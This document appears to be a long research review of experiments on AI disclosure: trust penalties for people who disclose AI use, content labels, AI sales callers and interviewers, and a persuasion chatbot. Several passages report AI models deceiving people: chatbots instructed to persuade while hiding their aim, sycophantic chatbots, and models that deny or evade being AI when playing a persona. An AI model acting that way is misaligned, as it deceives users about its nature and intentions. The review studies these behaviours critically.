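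Even participants who knew AI well and used it often had less trust in people who disclosed using it. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. One group learned that the director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of about 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the disclosure would trust the director less about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference.

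The study had few participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations, although a replication with the same design found the same pattern. A dismissal notice also probably produces a stronger reaction than most messages would, because most people would expect a manager to write it personally.

### The explanation by lost legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty by a loss of legitimacy, meaning that others see the person's conduct as less proper for the setting. Many workplaces have an unwritten expectation that people do their own work. Someone who discloses using AI appears to have broken it, and people become warier of someone who departs from usual practice. Three of the 2025 experiments supported this explanation.

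The follow-up divides legitimacy into typicality (whether people normally work this way), commitment (whether the person is making an effort and taking responsibility) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects the person's own judgement). Schilke and Reimann argue that people judge typicality first, quickly and without much thought. People consider the harder questions about commitment and authenticity only if the practice seems unusual, and their answers then lower their trust.

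Ratings in the warehouse experiment fitted this sequence. Typicality had almost no link to trust once the analysis accounted for commitment and authenticity, as we would expect if typicality affects trust through them. But the researchers varied only the disclosure and measured the three perceptions, so participants may have rated the director as less committed because they already trusted the director less. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their design can't establish the order.

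Their other evidence comes from written interviews with 130 Americans, who imagined an acquaintance in human resources telling them that she had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns explained them under three headings. They wrote mostly about how unusual the practice was under "cognitive legitimacy", about effort under "pragmatic legitimacy", and about sincerity under "moral legitimacy". However, the questions had defined these terms, respectively, as what people see as common practice, doing a job properly, and being right and sincere, so the answers were bound to follow the definitions to some extent.

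The complaints themselves are more informative. One person wrote that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and another that she could seem to be "taking the easy route". Both objected to her using AI, although they had been asked whether her disclosure was appropriate. The other 54 people, about two in five, had no concerns, and the researchers did not ask them why.

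### Does honesty backfire?

Disclosing AI use lowers trust compared with staying silent and never being found out, which news reports often sum up as honesty backfiring. But the people who saw only a loading symbol in the warehouse experiment had no reason to think that AI had written the notice. The gap between the groups therefore reflects, at least in part, what people think of an AI-written dismissal once they know about it. A director who says nothing keeps the staff's trust because they don't know that AI wrote the notice.

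Disclosing AI use lowers trust less than being found out does. In the 2025 experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector. The audience learns that AI was involved either way, so the difference is probably the credit people get for disclosing it themselves.

One result does support the claim that being honest about AI use lowers trust. Disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. If people objected only to the use of AI, disclosure should not lower trust among those who already knew about it. Schilke and Reimann suggest that a disclosure draws attention to the practice and makes people question whether it is appropriate. Some of the loss of trust may therefore come from the disclosure itself.

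Suppose disclosing AI use always lowers trust by *D*, while staying silent lowers it by *E* only if the AI use is discovered, which happens with probability *p*. Someone who cares only about keeping trust then does better on average by staying silent when *p* × *E* < *D*, or *p* < *D*/*E*. If disclosure lowers trust by 16% and discovery lowers it by 24% (an invented figure), silence is better as long as the chance of discovery is below two thirds.

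The chance of discovery is probably much lower than that for a single email, but it adds up over a long working relationship. If each undisclosed use has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of 20 is discovered is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This ignores the recipient's interest in knowing, which doesn't depend on whether the sender would get caught.

Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, although we might expect people to forgive a required statement more readily because it tells them little about the speaker's character. By contrast, in Paunov and colleagues' experiments on defaults, a voluntary explanation worked better than one the law required.

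A disclosure mandate is also unfair if few people obey it, because only those who disclose lose trust. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend strict enforcement, and their summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, mentions AI detectors as one means. Glessmer doubts that detectors are good enough, and people who were falsely accused would lose trust too.

### Smaller effects on the work itself

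The Arizona experiments mostly measured trust in a person or organisation. People's opinion of the work may change less. In a representative British survey, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For a randomly chosen half, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

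| Outcome | Change with the AI label |
|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (5-point scale) | −0.163 |
| Interest in learning more (4-point scale) | −0.096 |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.022 (could be chance) |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.014 (could be chance) |

Readers rated the labelled article slightly less accurate, by about 4% of the scale's range, but were no less likely to support the policy it described. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans. Most of them believed labels that attributed policy messages to an AI or a human expert, but the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were.

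The British study was limited too, because it used one topic and showed people the label only after they had read the article. Because the study named ChatGPT, people's opinions of that product may also have affected the results.

Other researchers have found a penalty in different kinds of writing. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found one in a preregistered experiment with 547 people, both for messages AI had written and for messages it had only helped with. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated a piece lower if they believed AI had written it or helped with it, and the loss of perceived authenticity accounted for the effect.

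But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of labels on how much 254 people enjoyed two very short stories or how creative they thought the stories were. With about 85 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants did estimate that a story labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

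In a meta-analysis, AI labels worsened consumers' responses by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29), less than half the effect in the warehouse experiment. The results vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a drop of 1.20 to a rise of 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an AI label would improve consumers' responses in about a third of settings.

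Some of this variation depends on the product. MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade article, reports research in which disclosures lowered advertisements' click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. This fits the legitimacy account, since people rarely buy handmade products because they are efficient to make.

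### Whether better wording helps

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the statement said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output.

Readers may still take a bare label to mean more than it does. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants believed labelled headlines less, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because they assumed AI had written the whole article. A more specific disclosure could correct that assumption.

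*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI disclosure on news readers. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute and gave each 12 short articles, which ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles carried no disclosure. On each of the other eight, one group saw a single line about AI use, while the other saw a paragraph listing what the AI had done, with a note that humans had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

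Prajod and colleagues told everyone to read the disclosure, but six people said in interviews that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six, leaving 34 people.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 (everyone) | 16 | 18 |
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
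| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure did not measurably lower trust. The paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.94 to 9.18, but not in political ones. It also made people less willing to subscribe, though the groups were very small. When it accompanied articles that AI had largely written, 4 of 18 people would subscribe, compared with 17 of 34 when there was no disclosure. With one more subscriber in the disclosure group, this difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

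The two disclosures also differed in content. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional uses of AI, not just the length, as the New York patients may have reacted to the additional companies mentioned in a longer consent request. Everyone also read the articles without a disclosure first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change between sessions.

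Asked which version they preferred, 22 of the 34 readers chose the paragraph, even though it had lowered trust, and 11 chose the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested adding a way to get more detail on request. This seems a sensible compromise, though Prajod and colleagues didn't test it, and the evidence on cookie banners and settings pages suggests that few readers would open the details.

Explaining why AI was used can also help. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. Readers reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost savings or only said the image was AI-generated. Even so, they trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. People seem more accepting when the stated reason benefits them or a third party rather than the discloser, much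 as with companies' explanations of their defaults.

### Process labels and harm labels

Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk summarises, compared process labels, which describe how a social media post was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Both made people less likely to believe misleading posts. But process labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and harm labels were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

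*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that all the images in that experiment were both AI-generated and misleading. So the experiment couldn't show whether a process label would unfairly discredit an honest AI-generated illustration, or how people would respond to a false post with a real photograph.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose study LeeYouk also summarises, found that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with them, as intended. But people also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. They were treating a label about the image's origin as a judgement on whether the claim was true.

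The extra belief in unlabelled posts resembles the implied truth effect. When only some items carry a warning, people take its absence as a sign that the others are sound. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that earlier research found this effect even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

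When a platform puts warnings on false posts, it is reasonable to trust the posts without warnings somewhat more. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts are false and the platform puts warnings on 10 of the false ones. Of the 90 posts without a warning, 10 are false, so the risk has fallen from 20% to 11%. But if AI-made and human-made posts are false equally often, labelling the AI-made ones leaves the risk among the unlabelled posts at 20%, so it is a mistake to trust those posts more because they have no label.

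When labelling is incomplete, people may also mistake unlabelled AI images for real photographs. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. If half of all the images on a platform were AI-made and it labelled 61% of those, about 28% of the unlabelled images would be AI-made.

AI labels can also directly increase belief in false posts. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin, a doctoral candidate in China. Lin showed 433 people eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease, four true and four false, with a red AI label on a random selection. The label lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts by more.

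Lin suggests that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes confident false claims more believable, but also see them as cold and unaccountable, which makes careful explanations less believable. A simpler possibility is that the label only made readers less sure of their first impressions. Lin had chosen true posts that people in a pretest found credible and false posts that they found rather implausible, so this doubt would move ratings of both towards the middle. With just four true and four false posts, and a Chinese audience that may be friendlier to AI than Western ones, the result needs a replication before anyone bases policy on it. Still, the label didn't help these readers tell true posts from false ones.

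### Lower trust and better-judged trust

Most of these experiments show people identical work with and without a disclosure, so any difference in ratings looks like bias. But outside the laboratory, quality varies, and the fact that AI wrote something may be useful evidence of how good it is.

Suppose that 4% of a newspaper's human-written articles and 8% of its AI-written articles contain a serious error. A reader who trusts the AI-written ones slightly less is right to do so, although this would count as prejudice in an experiment with identical articles. If AI makes as many errors as humans or fewer, the reader is wrong. The size of a disclosure penalty therefore doesn't show whether the lower trust is justified.

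A better test of disclosure is whether it helps people tell good work from bad. In the Zurich experiments, people doubted true and false headlines alike. Those results, along with the experiments by Lin and by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, suggest that a label alone gives people little help with this. The news readers' source-checking is more encouraging, because disclosure ought to prompt people to check. Prajod and colleagues had meant to treat checking as a sign of distrust, but in interviews 22 people gave interest in the topic as a reason for it and 19 mentioned trust.

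Readers' guesses can't replace disclosure. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to assess research abstracts that were written by a human, written by an AI, or written by a human and edited by an AI. Participants couldn't reliably tell which was which but were confident in their guesses, and their beliefs about AI involvement affected their ratings. They rated the AI-edited abstracts highest and the fully AI-written ones lowest, a difference that a statement saying only "AI was used" would not have distinguished.

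In an experiment by Rae, which Akpinar and colleagues summarise, people trusted the quality of the text equally whether or not AI had helped, but they saw creators who used AI as less qualified and as having made less effort. The judgement about effort may often be right. A professor who uses AI for grading probably spends less time on each essay, and students may reasonably mind even if the grades are accurate.

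### From ratings to behaviour

Most evidence for the penalty comes from studies in which people imagined a situation and rated a stranger. Schilke and Reimann point out that their follow-up measured trust at a first encounter and may not apply to established relationships. Many New York patients accepted AI note-taking because they already trusted their doctor, and a colleague of ten years may get similar leeway. Two of the news readers also said they care more about who discloses than about what is disclosed.

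The fall in click-through rates that MediaCat reports is closer to real behaviour than these ratings, but people lose nothing by not clicking on an advertisement. The news readers said whether they would subscribe to a fictional outlet, and nobody had to pay. To measure the penalty in practice, researchers could add a truthful disclosure to a random selection of real messages and count replies, complaints and repeat business over several months.

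### Whether the penalty will shrink

In the follow-up, Schilke and Reimann predict that if people react badly to AI use because it seems unusual, they should react less badly as it becomes common. Once using AI seems normal, people may never ask about commitment and authenticity, even if they would have had doubts about both.

The British survey offers some support. Before the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of the participants a short text explaining that generative AI can write like a human and that news media had begun to use it. They expected the text to make the label more damaging, but the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less among people who read it. Judging from the overall figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the text and 0.08 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the text made AI seem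 more normal. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and the text did not change the label's effect on any other outcome.

Personal experience with AI doesn't seem to have the same effect. In the 2025 experiments, frequent users also penalised disclosure, and Schilke and Reimann observe that people "condemn others for using AI—even when doing so themselves". They also cite a global survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work. These findings are compatible if trust depends on whether people think AI use is acceptable in a particular role. Someone may use AI for emails every day and still think a professor should grade essays personally.

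The penalty could therefore largely disappear for routine business letters once people assume that software helps with all of them, but last much longer for poems, condolences and dismissals, where people want evidence that somebody thought about them. If so, an assistant that handles both kinds of message would need to treat them differently.

Repeating the British survey with the same article and label would be a better test than comparing old and new experiments, which won't settle the question because the AI systems, tasks and participants have also changed. The survey took place in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure.

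## How do people respond when an AI agent says what it is?

Some people hang up or refuse to buy when a caller says it is an AI. In a text chat with an obvious chatbot, the same statement barely changes how persuasive the chatbot is, but saying what it is trying to achieve can halve its influence. These results come from live contact with an AI, whereas most studies of the disclosure penalty asked people to rate someone they had only imagined.

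### AI callers

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early field experiment with a financial services company. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot, all following a highly structured script. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the call opened by disclosing the chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

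Customers who heard the disclosure were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same chatbot had matched the proficient workers. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect on customers who had used AI before.

The negative effect of disclosure was also smaller when customers were told late. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the publisher's announcement of the study, describes versions in which customers learned about the chatbot only after the conversation or after buying something. But customers who find out after paying can't use that information to decide whether to buy.

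*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on calls from YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot phones drivers to offer loads. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. In some versions the chatbot introduced itself as an AI, and in some it used interjections and filler words, such as "well" and "uh", to sound more human. The paper's online appendix gives the results for each version.

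| Change compared with a plain voice and no disclosure | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, AI disclosed | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Human-like voice, no disclosure | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Human-like voice, AI disclosed | +1.8 points (could be chance) | +15.0 points |

When the agent had a plain voice, fewer drivers responded if it disclosed that it was an AI, but overall interest in the loads did not detectably fall. Among drivers who responded, those who had heard the disclosure were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be interested. So most of the drivers put off by the disclosure would probably have turned the load down anyway.

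Human-like speech made up for the lost responses only in comparison with the plain voice. Among drivers who heard the human-like voice, disclosure still lowered the response rate by 5.5 points. It is also unclear from the response rates whether drivers liked the voice better or stopped believing the announcement. In the sample transcripts, the chatbot calls itself an AI in its greeting and "the dispatcher" in its next sentence, the same name it uses in the calls without disclosure. A chatbot says "uh" only to sound like a person, so the design partly works against the disclosure.

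Disclosure reduced purchases by 79.7% in the 2019 study and reduced the share of drivers who responded by 11 percentage points in the 2026 study. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a relative fall and the second is an absolute one. If, hypothetically, 5 in 100 customers had bought without the disclosure, a 79.7% fall would leave about 1 in 100, a drop of 4 points. In the 2026 study, disclosure had no detectable effect on drivers' interest in the load, the outcome closest to a sale.

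The calls also differed in purpose, since the customers heard a sales pitch and the drivers were offered work through a platform they had joined to find loads. The publication dates are misleading too. The drivers' experiment appeared in a 2026 journal issue, but the company had already adopted the human-like speech by December 2022, so the calls took place before then. Only repeating the same script with similar people could show whether people mind AI callers less than they used to.

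### Job interviews with an AI

In spring 2025, a recruitment firm used an AI voice agent named Anna AI to interview applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

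| Share of applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Led to a started job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Led to at least a month in the job | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, or about one extra offer per hundred applications. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted more offers, while 36% had predicted fewer. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain mainly to better interviews. The AI covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. In the 2026 version of their paper, they also find that the AI's interviews did not lead to less productive hires.

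Applicants did not seem to feel much resentment about being interviewed by an AI. They accepted offers at similar rates after AI and human interviews, and survey respondents were about as willing to recommend the firm after an AI interview (8.97 out of 10) as after a human one (8.84). Respondents found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% after human interviews). However, only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who had abandoned the interview in annoyance may have been the least likely to answer.

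In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. That refusal rate is low, but the applicants wanted a job and had been offered no other way to interview for it.

The group with a choice is better evidence of what applicants wanted, and 78% of them chose the AI. This was close to an active choice, except that the AI phoned applicants who did not choose within a set time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some of the 78% may have chosen the AI while it was already on the line, when continuing was easiest. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human.

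The experiment can't isolate the effect of the announcement, because no group had an AI interviewer that didn't say it was one. The 12% gap is between a disclosed AI and a human, so it already includes any applicants whom the disclosure put off, and better interviewing more than made up for them. The announcement also reassured applicants that a machine would not decide whether to reject them, and nobody has tested how they would have reacted without that reassurance.

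Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI was substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay late debts. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid less. One possible reason for the contrast with job interviews is that an interviewer offers applicants a chance at something they want, while a debt collector asks people to part with money.

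A company could also explain why an AI is calling. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which an AI phones about 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half of them hear an extra sentence giving a reason, for instance that using AI gets them an earlier appointment. The trial would test in real calls whether people accept AI more readily when the reason benefits them, as the experiment on AI news images suggested.

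The calls were due to end in December 2025, but Grabe and Lübke do not appear to have published any results. The registration describes the assignment as random for each customer, but also states that everyone due a call on a given day belongs to the same group. If the company assigned whole days, the trial has fewer than 30 independent units instead of 8,000, and differences between days could look like an effect of the wording.

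### A label on an obvious chatbot

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI chatbot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The researchers presented each conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds.

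Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notices differed. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, stating that they were talking to an AI chatbot and not a person. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply days later, covers this kind of notice.

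The remaining participants saw the same card with an added statement: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The addition also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that the chatbot had been told not to mention any of this.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label with purpose and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
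| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The AI label had no measurable effect on the shift. The researchers' statistical model put the change at 0.06 points, and the data rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so people had not overlooked it.

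The label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The average effect of identity disclosure is roughly the share of people who would otherwise have taken the AI for a human, multiplied by the effect on each person who learns the truth. Suppose learning the truth would cut a person's shift by 5 points. If only 2% of people don't already know, the label lowers the average shift by 0.1 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. On a phone line where 60% of people believe they are talking to a human, the same label would lower the average shift by 3 points.

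The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about phone agents. Reminding people of what they already knew had no effect in it, whereas in Schilke and Reimann's experiments disclosure lowered trust even among people who already knew about the AI. Those participants were judging a person who had used AI for work they were expected to do themselves, an expectation that doesn't apply to a chatbot.

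Telling people that they are talking to an AI can have much effect only if they didn't already know, and even then they may react less than one might expect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people took it for an AI or a human. Whether someone cares probably depends on what the conversation is for. An argument about tax policy is as good or bad whoever makes it, while a customer buying a financial product may want to know that a person is responsible for the advice.

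### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Adding the purpose and instructions to the AI label reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People who read the fuller notice mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

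Disclosing a chatbot's purpose thus disadvantages whoever deploys it, and a campaign that discloses it voluntarily will do worse than one that doesn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a trade-off, because governments might also want to use persuasive chatbots to inform people.

The researchers didn't measure whether people ended up better informed, so being persuaded less doesn't necessarily mean they judged better. If the chatbot's facts were accurate, people who dismissed them may have missed something useful. But the chatbot was designed to present one-sided facts, and people who know that a speaker would give only favourable evidence, whatever the full evidence showed, have good reason to change their minds less. On that view, a shift of 6.3 points may be closer to a reasonable reaction than 13.1, though the experiment doesn't show how large the shift should be.

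It is also unclear which part of the notice had the effect. The fuller card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these. The orders to conceal may well explain much of the effect, because participants in every group could have guessed which side a campaign's chatbot was on, but few would have guessed that it had been told to hide its aim. An honest chatbot would have no such orders, so a plain notice like "This assistant works for the campaign for lower rail fares" might have a much smaller effect. Showing each group only one of the three elements would settle this.

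The effect might also differ outside a survey. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds before they could continue, whereas people can ignore a message from a real campaign. The notice may also have less effect as people get used to it, as seems to happen with permission prompts. A purpose statement also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and a claim about an AI's instructions is harder to check than a label saying "AI".

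### Warnings about flattery

An AI's purpose can also be something people enjoy, such as flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

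Participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The simplest stated that the chatbot was an AI and not human. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behavior has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner again made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot a little less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as those who saw no banner.

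These results don't rule out a useful effect from the warnings. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and three of the four confidence intervals for the flattery warnings include a benefit slightly larger than that. The flattery warnings do seem weaker than the purpose notice in the British experiment, which reduced persuasion by about 0.25 standard deviations, though the two studies measured different things.

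Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery affects feelings that a warning doesn't change, and neither warning made people feel less understood or validated. People may also believe that a warning applies to others but not to them. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment leaves open a simpler one. The banner warned that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong, although its instructions were to take their side. A user could read the warning and conclude that this time the chatbot agreed because they were right. A banner stating "This chatbot has instructions to say that you were justified" would have been more accurate and much harder to dismiss.

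### Bargaining with someone's AI

Users who send an AI agent to negotiate for them need to know whether the other side will treat it worse than it would treat a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 participants play a game in which three players decide how to split 12 points. At least two had to agree on a split, so two players could leave the third with nothing. Participants played ten rounds with the same opponents, and a randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

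Every player was human, but each saw opponents labelled "Human" or "AI", so any difference in treatment came from the label and not from how well an AI bargains. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 against £0.88). Opponents left them out of more agreements, which explained 29% of the gap, and the rest came from the worse terms they got when included. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

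The instructions described the AI players to some groups as independent agents and to others as acting on behalf of a human. The researchers had expected people to be kinder to an AI that represented someone, because a person would lose the money. The gap was £0.16 with independent agents and £0.15 with representatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the researchers couldn't quite rule out a small benefit from representing a human.

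Saying that an AI acts for a human partly discloses its purpose, but this didn't clearly protect the person behind the AI. If the result carries over to real negotiations, a tenant whose assistant introduces itself as an AI before asking for lower rent might get a worse deal than one who writes personally. But the landlord would at least know that the tenant exists, while the players had only a general description of an unknown human.

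People can be more cooperative with an AI when they can talk to it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation with a known AI was 49% without communication and 84% after a single exchange of messages. When people could chat, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. Their most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but to repay a human in kind.

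In the bargaining game, by contrast, players chose splits on a grid, and one player could gain points only if another lost some. So an AI agent may face less of a penalty when it can explain itself and both sides can gain, as when it arranges a repair that suits the landlord and the tenant. There is less reason to expect this when it negotiates the rent.

### Do AI systems admit to being AI?

A phone call has no screen to show a label, so a person who suspects that the caller is an AI may ask. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that an AI should always tell the truth when someone asks directly. They distinguish an AI's identity from its role, so an AI playing a maths tutor can truthfully call itself a maths tutor but not a human.

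The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how six AI models behave. They asked each model 20 versions of the question in text under each of 35 sets of background instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model. They counted both lies and evasive answers as failures.

| Background instructions | How often the models admitted to being AI |
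|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, for most models |
| Play a named person | Under half the time, for most models |
| Play a named person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play a named person and never admit to being AI | Under 1.5% of the time, for every model |

The drop with a simple role is the most worrying result for ordinary products. The instruction "You are Jane, aged 20" doesn't tell the model to lie, yet most of the models usually failed to give a straight answer. Companies write similar instructions for customer service. *RealityTest* (2026), a later test of the same behaviour, includes one in which the model is a bank's customer service representative on a call about an unrecognised charge. A bank could use such an instruction without meaning to deceive anyone.

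Gausen and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to disclose when asked. The model still disclosed that it was AI less than 25% of the time when its other instructions forbade this. Spoken answers followed no consistent pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while the result for Hume's EVI varied with the instructions.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave better. Each test was also a single question in English with no conversation before it. After ten minutes with an agent, a person might press harder about what it is, or might have stopped wondering.

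An AI that always admits what it is when asked helps only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of scam calls that use a relative's cloned voice to demand a ransom, where a frightened parent is unlikely to stop and check. The customers in the 2019 sales experiment also had little reason to ask, since the chatbot sold as well as a proficient worker. People who are sure they are talking to a human need to be told at the start of the call that they aren't, but disclosure at that point reduced the company's sales the most.

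## What happens when AI is adopted silently and later discovered?

An organisation that would lose customers by announcing its use of AI may decide to say nothing. This does it little harm as long as no one finds out. But in the few experiments that compare the two, people lose more trust in an organisation when someone else reveals its use of AI than when it discloses this at the start. How often people discover undisclosed AI use is unknown.

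### An experiment with health messages

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, randomly divided 1,500 American adults into five groups in December 2024. They showed participants four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss.

Two groups saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited each post. A third group saw a statement that no AI was involved, and a fourth saw nothing about AI. The fifth group also saw nothing about AI until after the last post, when its members read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

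| Outcome | AI disclosed on the posts | AI revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts (7-point scale) | −0.18 | Rated before the news |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC (7-point scale) | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.51 |
| Odds of answering a question about the posts correctly | 17% lower | Answered before the news |

Disclosing AI use at the start made the posts slightly less believable but left trust in the CDC almost unchanged. Learning that AI use had been concealed lowered that trust by about 0.36 standard deviations. Whether the badge said AI had "edited" or "generated" the posts made no detectable difference.

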